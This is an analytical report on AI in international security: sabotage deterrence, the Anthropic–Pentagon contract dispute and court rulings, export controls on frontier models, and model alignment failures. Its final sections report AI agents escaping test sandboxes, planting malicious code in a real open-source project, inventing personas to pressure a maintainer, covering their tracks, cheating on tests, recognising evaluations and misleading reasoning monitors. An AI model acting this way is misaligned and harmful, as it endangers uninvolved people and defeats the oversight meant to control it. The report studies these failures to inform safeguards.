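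A state can sabotage a rival's AI project only if it has noticed the project. Pruet and colleagues suggest that an important advance inside a small data centre might be almost impossible to see from outside. Supporters of MAIM reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on rival AI projects, and that cyber commands prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. This is a good answer to the objection that states wouldn't try, but it doesn't show that they would succeed. Spies might easily spot a vast new data centre but miss a training method that made an old one five times as productive.

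It is also hard to say when a project has gone too far. A nuclear explosion is an unmistakable event, whereas AI advances through better models released every few months. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count setting thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no tidy technical solution. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI improves gradually, the weaker side has little motive to attack, since it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If AI improves abruptly, the weaker side has a strong motive but perhaps very little time. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only early, because a leader that is far enough ahead has already trained the systems it needs.

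The worst risk of sabotage is escalation. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", according to AI Frontiers. Supporters of the threat answer that it is self-defence, since other states could regard a bid for dominance as an act of war. But a state whose data centre was bombed might not accept that description, and it would have nuclear weapons too. Covert sabotage is safer and therefore a more believable threat, but it achieves less. If it delayed the leader by three months, a six-month lead would shrink to three, and the saboteur would have to get in again before the lead grew back.

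MAIM is thus more convincing as a prediction that states will spy on and interfere with each other's AI projects than as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence. Two papers, each sharing an author with the RAND commentary, propose less threatening policies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to become more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI takes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) would add mutual restraint and assurances.

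### How a leader could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained the power to do so. A promise alone proves little, because a country planning domination would make the same promise to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable.

In their model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it, m, is at least as large as V, what the leader would gain from dominating its rivals. If dominance is worth 100 and the damage to its reputation is 10, it breaks its promise. Spending 10 on goodwill beforehand doesn't help, because that money is gone whatever the leader does later. AI makes the problem harder by raising V, and by enriching the leader so much that a penalty that looks severe today might seem trivial. One president's restraint is also weak evidence of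 how the next will act.

Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas include giving a third country control of valuable assets. For example, the United States could keep a large share of its AI chips there and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if America attacked a rival. Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. They admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today, and rivals would still have to verify that it had no secret arsenal, which is also a central difficulty for treaties.

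More ordinary steps could begin sooner. Developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and the Pentagon could stop withholding details of secret AI-derived weapons from most members of the relevant committees. These steps would make a sudden attack harder to order, but none would physically prevent one.

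Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack, because a rival would be uncertain about several things. Suppose it thinks being dominated would be ten times as bad as fighting a war now to prevent it. It then has reason to attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10%. If it sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that America will then get it and a 50% chance that America would then abuse it, the combined chance is 12.5%, and it attacks. If America's conduct lowers the chance of abuse to 20%, the combined chance falls to 5%, and it waits.

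Real governments don't calculate this precisely, but the example shows why modest measures could matter and why boasting could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which can only raise a rival's estimate of what America would do with a lead.

### What to measure

The acceleration argument is the easiest part to test. Developers could give similar research teams the same chips and problems, let only some of them use the newest models, and publish how much sooner those teams finished. A large difference would show that chips are not yet the main limit. Pruet and colleagues call for large studies of this kind across science. For military purposes, the time from finished design to weapon in service matters just as much. If that time stayed at five years while AI research sped up fivefold, rivals would usually have time to respond.

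Navies could test whether AI threatens submarines by using it to hunt their own, with the crews free to use decoys and jamming. They would keep the results secret, but outsiders could watch what nuclear states did next. A country that began moving warheads off its submarines, or put more of its land-based missiles on high alert, would probably have lost some confidence in its ability to hide its submarines.

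A government could also test whether sabotage is practical by asking its spies to work out, from outside, what a consenting domestic company was training. The company would then tell the government whether they were right. If the spies missed a large jump in capability at home, they would probably miss one in a rival country, and a threat to stop such projects in time would not be very credible.

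## Whether governments or companies decide on use

Private companies hold the American lead in AI, so the government can use their models only if they cooperate or the law can compel them. In 2026 the government tried to compel Anthropic twice. The Pentagon demanded that the company drop two limits on military use, and the Commerce Department stopped it from serving foreigners. Officials were able to shut Anthropic out of defence work and get its best models switched off, each within days, but they could not make it supply a model on their terms.

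### What each side can do

| Holder | Lever | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Model weights | Running, retraining or withdrawing the model | Copies already on government networks stay there |
| Company | Staff | Building the next model, or resigning | Rivals employ similar people |
| Company | Safeguards | Making the model refuse some tasks | Users find ways round them |
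| Company | Contract terms | Forbidding some uses by agreement | The company can't see what happens on secret networks |
| Company | Choice of customers | Declining to sell | Another supplier may step in |
| Government | Procurement | Refusing to buy, and barring contractors from using a product in government work | The government loses the product too |
| Government | Export law | Requiring a licence before foreigners get access | No court has settled whether it covers access to a model |
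| Government | Emergency production powers | Putting defence orders ahead of other customers | They may not reach changes to the product |
| Government | Classification | Deciding who may know how the model is used | Company engineers need clearances to help |
| Government | Licensing | Blocking a release until the model passes a review | A general system would need a new law |
| Government | Seizure | Taking over the company or its weights | It needs legal authority, money and willing staff |

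A company loses most of its control once its model runs on a classified network. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude there, and it can't alter the model or switch it off. But Anthropic decides how to train the next model, and the government has to keep getting new ones because models go out of date within months. The government can quickly stop a sale or a release, but it has much more trouble making engineers build something they don't want to.

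### The two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a largely undisputed history of how their relationship with Anthropic, Claude's developer, broke down. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than the public gets. Those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked with Anthropic on this basis for months. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

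That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform for all its staff and asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Hindustan Times, citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic reduced 25 pages of restrictions to two, which it refused to drop. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk implies that it is a danger to the armed forces, while compelling it to serve implies that it is essential to them.

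Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful uses but ruled out domestic mass surveillance, and barred the models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy required human control. It also said it would run the models on its own cloud servers with its safeguards in place. The weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's refusal because Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and the Pentagon can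 rewrite that policy. Lin describes a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Amodei was criticizing a competitor, but the published wording partly supports him on autonomous weapons.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Both let the defence secretary exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk in slightly different words.

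| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
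| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won 2–1 on 25 September |

Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, suspended the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same two restrictions had been in force for two years, and no one in the government had called them a security risk.

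The procedure was also poor. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and Lin found no sign that he had. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The government's reasons also changed. In March it said that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When it became clear that Anthropic could not do this, the government argued that the company might poison a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do the same with an update.

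The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin rejected only one of the company's main claims, that Trump had exceeded his own constitutional powers. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

The appeals court was applying the broader law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, cited Claude's refusal of tasks that government users requested and a dispute over whether Anthropic's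 terms barred Claude's use in an operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

The majority disagreed with Lin on speech. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that officials had kept doing business with the company during years of public advocacy by Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the judges accepted a "clean break" as reasonable because checking each use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. They also thought it was enough to let Anthropic respond after the decision, given the need to act quickly.

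Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read as describing hostile and deceptive acts because the verbs around it do. Otherwise, a contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction would have to give in to the secretary or risk being labeled a threat to the nation.

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, since the appeals judges agreed that the narrower law requires a bad motive. Their disagreement about retaliation is harder to reconcile. They also understood the technology differently. Lin found that the two limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce them through training. The refusals Lin discusses involved the ordinary commercial model at a public health agency, so they are weak evidence about Claude Gov. Katsas's worry is more reasonable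 for future versions, because the Pentagon's testers may not find everything a new model has learned to refuse.

But that worry applies to every developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. According to National Law Review, the ruling could even reach an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. CCIA, a technology trade association, shares this concern, although it had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

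Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the ban as binding in defence work.

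### A ban with exceptions

Parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models or soon returned to them. Within weeks of the designation, the company released Mythos Preview, and the White House budget office began writing rules so that agencies could use it. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying it in April. In mid-July, the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later, it told them they did not have to do so immediately.

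Michael went on television to defend the ban on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", and that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two in the court record, and he did not explain the difference.

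The exceptions weaken the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its products, since an agency that believed this would be unlikely to give Anthropic's models access to sensitive networks. The Pentagon's simpler argument, that it wants suppliers that set no conditions, is unaffected. The ban held best where a competitor had a good substitute, but officials made exceptions for Mythos, which they thought they could not easily replace.

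### Eighteen days in June

The second dispute began with an executive order, signed by Trump on 2 June 2026, that set up a voluntary process for developers and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a Commerce Department letter of 12 June, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

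Another American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Someone using it could get help finding unknown flaws and writing exploits. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic still switched off both models for every customer that day, but left older ones such as Opus 4.8 running.

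On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the model to approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, which the public had used, stayed off while the government tested new safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department withdrew its directive on 30 June. International access to Fable 5 returned the next day with tighter filters.

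### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough to comply. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a *deemed export*.

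Suppose an American software firm has 2,000 engineers, 60 of them foreign nationals, who all use a coding tool built on Fable 5. The tool sends Anthropic requests under the firm's name, and some come from automated agents that several engineers share. Anthropic would have to know who was behind each request and that person's nationality, which the firm itself might need weeks to find out. Anthropic said it could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so the only safe way to comply was to cut off all users.

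The department acted through an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that particular exports need a licence. Such a letter can take effect at once, without a published rule. The letter cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown found several weak points in the legal basis. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if the software stayed where it was. A similar doubt applies to November's rule on rented chips. The ban also covered Canadians, which is odd because the rule behind it concerns only a few countries' spies.

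An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on some of these grounds, but the withdrawal may have left little for a judge to decide. The security concern itself was reasonable, given what Mythos-class models can do without filters.

### Vetting the models that followed

Another developer's customers also needed the government's approval. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company, evidently OpenAI with GPT-5.6, released new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider release. Officials thus got roughly the control over who used a powerful model that they had sought in their first letter to Anthropic, this time without sending a letter. The request was voluntary, but Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks, and any developer could see that refusing might have similar consequences.

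In August the administration discussed a broader review with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Hindustan Times reports that the review would cover risks involving biological weapons, secret government systems and the communications networks for nuclear weapons. Open models would be exempt, so the review could delay the spread of a hacking ability by only a few months.

The administration has changed how it talks about AI faster than it has changed its rules. In September the president decided to rename AI "super intelligence", a decision discussed in *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), and in October the administration announced a Super Intelligence Force. A new body can coordinate agencies, but it can't license or block models unless Congress has given that power to it or to an agency it directs. The voluntary process, the partner lists and the August talks do not amount to a licensing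 law, because a developer could still refuse to take part, and officials would then have to fall back on the disputed export powers.

### What allies learned

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning, and some firms' automated tasks stopped partway through. Their contracts gave them no remedy, because Anthropic was obeying the law. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), describes the order as closing a chokepoint, a place in a global network where one state can cut everyone else off. The US government published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be shut off overnight.

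The immediate harm was modest, since organisations don't need a frontier model to fix most of the weaknesses that attackers use. But a country whose hospitals and power companies come to rely on AI for defence could lose access during a crisis, perhaps when its government most disagreed with Washington. Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in an emergency, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

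Copying the Galileo solution would be much harder with AI. Few countries besides the United States and China have the chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a state that could just afford a $1 billion training run today would need $8 billion to $43 billion to stay at the frontier three years from now. A model also falls behind in months, while a satellite constellation keeps working for a decade or more.

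Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper protection. Allies could negotiate guarantees of access, own enough computers to run models at home, share facilities with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. Running a downloaded open-weight model protects a country from a sudden cut-off, but not from falling behind if China stops publishing new ones. A guarantee from Washington would cover the best models, but the president who gave it could break it. Having both is better than having either alone, because a country that can manage for six months on an open-weight model has time to bargain.

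### What nationalisation would take

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. This falls well short of nationalisation. If a contract clause is the only obstacle to a use, an order to supply Claude without that clause would be easy to carry out, though Anthropic would surely challenge it. If the model itself refuses the task, Anthropic's engineers would have to retrain it, and it is doubtful that the Act lets the president order a new product. An order also could not make Claude reliable enough for an autonomous weapon if it isn't already.

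Taking over the company would probably need a new law. The Act once included a general power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution, and Lin cites the case for that principle. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, which would be an obstacle to Ackerman's proposal to confiscate the companies without payment even if Congress supported it. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when it went public, roughly twice what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year.

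The government would then have to run what it had bought. President Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before, paid the owners and returned the lines in 1920. Tracks and engines kept their value through the change of control, but rivals would match seized model weights within months unless the same people kept improving them, and the government can't force researchers to stay. It appears to depend on them, since with the second letter in June it let Anthropic's foreign employees back in to work on Mythos 5, two weeks after barring them from the company's best models.

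A government that seized an AI developer would also need the data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies. If it seized only one developer, staff and customers could move to the others, but seizing them all would end the competition that has kept American models ahead.

Partial measures look more practical. Congress could require developers to store a copy of each frontier model on a secure government server, for use only in a declared emergency. It could also pay for a reserve of security-cleared engineers who know how to run the models. The state would then have models it could use if a company collapsed or refused to serve it, at a small fraction of the price. However, the server would be one more place from which someone could steal the weights.

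### Which side prevailed

The Pentagon is ahead on the question it cared about most. Its ban stands for now, contractors can't use Claude in defence work, and the Pentagon has another frontier supplier that accepts "all lawful uses". But Anthropic has kept both of its refusals, and Lin's ruling protects its other business from the government's retaliation. The appeals judges noted that the company's value had reportedly passed $900 billion since its exclusion. A smaller company might not have survived the same treatment, so the threat of it probably still frightens other companies.

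The government won the June dispute more clearly. It got the two models taken offline in a day, decided who could have Mythos 5 back first, and obtained tighter filters on Fable 5. Afterwards, at least one other developer showed the government the customer list before a launch. But the government did not get a ruling that any of this was lawful, and the next company to receive such a letter may fight it.

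In both disputes, each side could stop the other from acting much more easily than it could force the other to act. A company with a long lead would have more power in such a dispute, as the exceptions for Mythos suggest.

### What a settlement would have to specify

A stable settlement would first have to define what a company may refuse. One workable rule would let a supplier decline any use, lawful or not, and lose at most the contract in question. In return, the supplier would tell the government before signing what its model has learned to refuse, let the government test for refusals, and keep the agreed version available for a fixed period if the relationship ended. These terms would address most of Katsas's concern about a system that fails in battle. Congress would also need to amend section 4713 to specify whether a supplier must have a hostile motive before the government can call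 it a security risk.

Congress could settle much of the dispute by legislating on the two uses at issue. If the law limited both, companies would have less reason to add their own limits.

For releases, the law would have to specify which dangers justify blocking a model, what evidence officials must produce and who tests the model. An emergency order could, for example, lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Officials should have to consider narrower steps first, such as disabling only the functions that help with hacking. The law would also have to specify whether it covers open-weight models, and provide allied governments with notice and a way to keep essential services running.

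Limits on use are hardest to enforce when the use is secret. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so neither it nor the public could tell whether the Pentagon was keeping a promise about surveillance. Someone with security clearance and no stake in the contract, such as an inspector general who reports to Congress, would have to examine the records and be able to stop a use that broke the terms.

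## Whether the systems obey their holders

Courts and contracts can settle who may give a model orders, but the model may still not do what its holder meant. A model rewarded in training for finishing hard tasks may pursue a goal in ways nobody approved. Researchers use *alignment* to mean how reliably a model acts as people intend, including within the limits they set. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee alignment.

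When a weapon fails in this way, its owner suffers too. Suppose an intelligence agency tells an AI agent to get into one foreign ministry's network. The ministry's defences hold, so the agent hides malicious code in a free program that both the ministry and hospitals in three allied countries use. The agency has now unintentionally attacked its allies and probably alerted its target. In July 2026 a model tried something similar during a test.

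### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise to compare two cyber ranges. The institute ran seven models 122 times in total, asking each to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. To measure the models' full ability, it also switched off the developers' hacking filters, which stay on in the versions available to the public.

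In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions that AISI counted were part of one long effort by Mythos 5. The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

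The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

AISI's set-up was partly to blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope, and nobody had told it not to deceive people or use the internet in this way. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where the instructions were correct. The lack of a specific ban is also a weak excuse, because Anthropic's written principles for Claude already tell it to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive", as Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to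 fool humans* points out.

### Telling the model that the target was real

One possible explanation for the attack was an honest mistake, since Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in October (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet.

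With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point. Once the summary contained about four of the statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So it could work out that the attack was wrong when asked, but this didn't change what it did during the task. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap, although for three of them it nearly disappeared when the researchers reworded the question.

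When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often poor. The most common, which appeared in about 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one too. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 bad arguments, all in favour of carrying on. Less capable Claude models used them less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training data.

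Anthropic published its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day as AISI's. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when the company replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. According to the Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to hacking.

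### Other failures of control

In September, Anthropic reviewed four earlier incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

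Anthropic had said in July that these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what a model wrote about its own beliefs. Such statements can also mislead monitors. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

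OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the solution to a benchmark they were working on. Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview described an early version that escaped its isolated test computer after a tester told it to try, then posted details of the escape on public websites without being asked.

These cases had different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, noted that OpenAI's agents found their own way out, Anthropic's had a connection by accident, and AISI's had one on purpose. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Better monitoring would have limited the damage, but the lack of it doesn't explain why the models behaved as they did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and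 colleagues, 2026) also describes failures outside hacking, including agents that sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Staff opinion is weaker evidence than a test result, but these employees have seen models that outsiders can't examine, and many would presumably gain financially from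 a release.

### Better training, or better at spotting tests

On the optimistic reading, Mythos 5 was an unusually bad model and developers are already correcting the fault. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges in which the agent had already failed several times and could be tempted to attack an uninvolved party. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that party and, when it held back, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

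| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
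| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The three Claude models that came after Mythos 5 attacked in at most 1% of runs. Training may be part of the reason. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in an earlier AISI study of cheating on hacking tests, the five models cheated in 8 to 14% of runs, more capable models did not clearly cheat more, and AISI concluded that training methods had a large influence. If training causes much of the problem, developers can probably reduce it.

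A pessimistic explanation for the improvement is that the newer Claude models are better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, and its successors did so much more often. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and never attacks in those. If it attacks in 1% of runs overall, it must attack in 10% of the runs where it suspects nothing, which are the runs that best resemble real use. AISI says it can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from this awareness.

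OpenAI's models got worse with each release, going from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32%. GPT-5.5's 0% is not very reassuring, because the model mostly held back when it met practical obstacles, which a more capable successor could overcome. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have been less careful than it would be on the real internet.

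The results from Anthropic's replica of its own worst incident are less favorable to the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after writing that the setting was simulated. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based on its author's experience with AI agents, argues that models often cheat on very difficult tasks and don't disclose it. One user's experience can't establish a rate, but AISI's cheating study similarly found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

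Training has probably helped, because the fall from 60% to 1% is large and Anthropic has found one plausible cause. But the size of the real improvement is unknown, and evidence from OpenAI's models suggests that models won't automatically improve in this way as they become more capable.

### What this means for a military buyer

AISI's main reassurance, that its test conditions don't resemble public use, applies much less to an armed force. A military hacking unit would want internet access, hard targets and no filters against hacking, which is roughly what AISI gave Mythos 5. Invited customers already get part of that setup because Mythos 5 comes without Fable 5's filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

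Clear orders greatly reduce unauthorised attacks. The explicit ban cut Mythos 5's attacks from 25 in 25 runs to 3 in 25. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in one of the earlier incidents, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. A commander should therefore list the permitted targets and make sure every summary of the agent's work includes the list. But a 12% failure rate would be intolerable for an order not to attack a neutral country.

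Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, but even if the runs were independent, that would rule out only a true rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. An agency that sent out 1,000 agents under similar conditions could still see as many as ten attack the wrong party.

Armed forces also use the same systems in exercises and in combat. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test will pass its trials but may behave differently in war. A model may also act recklessly against real targets if it misidentifies a real operation as an exercise.

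A buyer therefore needs protections that work even if the model misbehaves. It can restrict which networks the agent can reach, use a separate system to monitor the agent live and block forbidden actions, and require a person's approval before the agent touches anything outside the named target. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, partly because Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic's pre-deployment review, once staff were using it. On a classified network, where the developer can't see what happens, the military would have to carry out these measures itself.

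These precautions take time, and speed is the main thing AI adds to hacking. In its January memorandum, the Pentagon accepted imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. That tradeoff is reasonable for a model that drafts reports, since a person can discard a bad draft, but not for an agent that could attack an ally's hospital. All of this concerns accidental faults, which are probably easier to find than a loyalty someone has deliberately hidden in a model.

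### Tests that a model can't recognise

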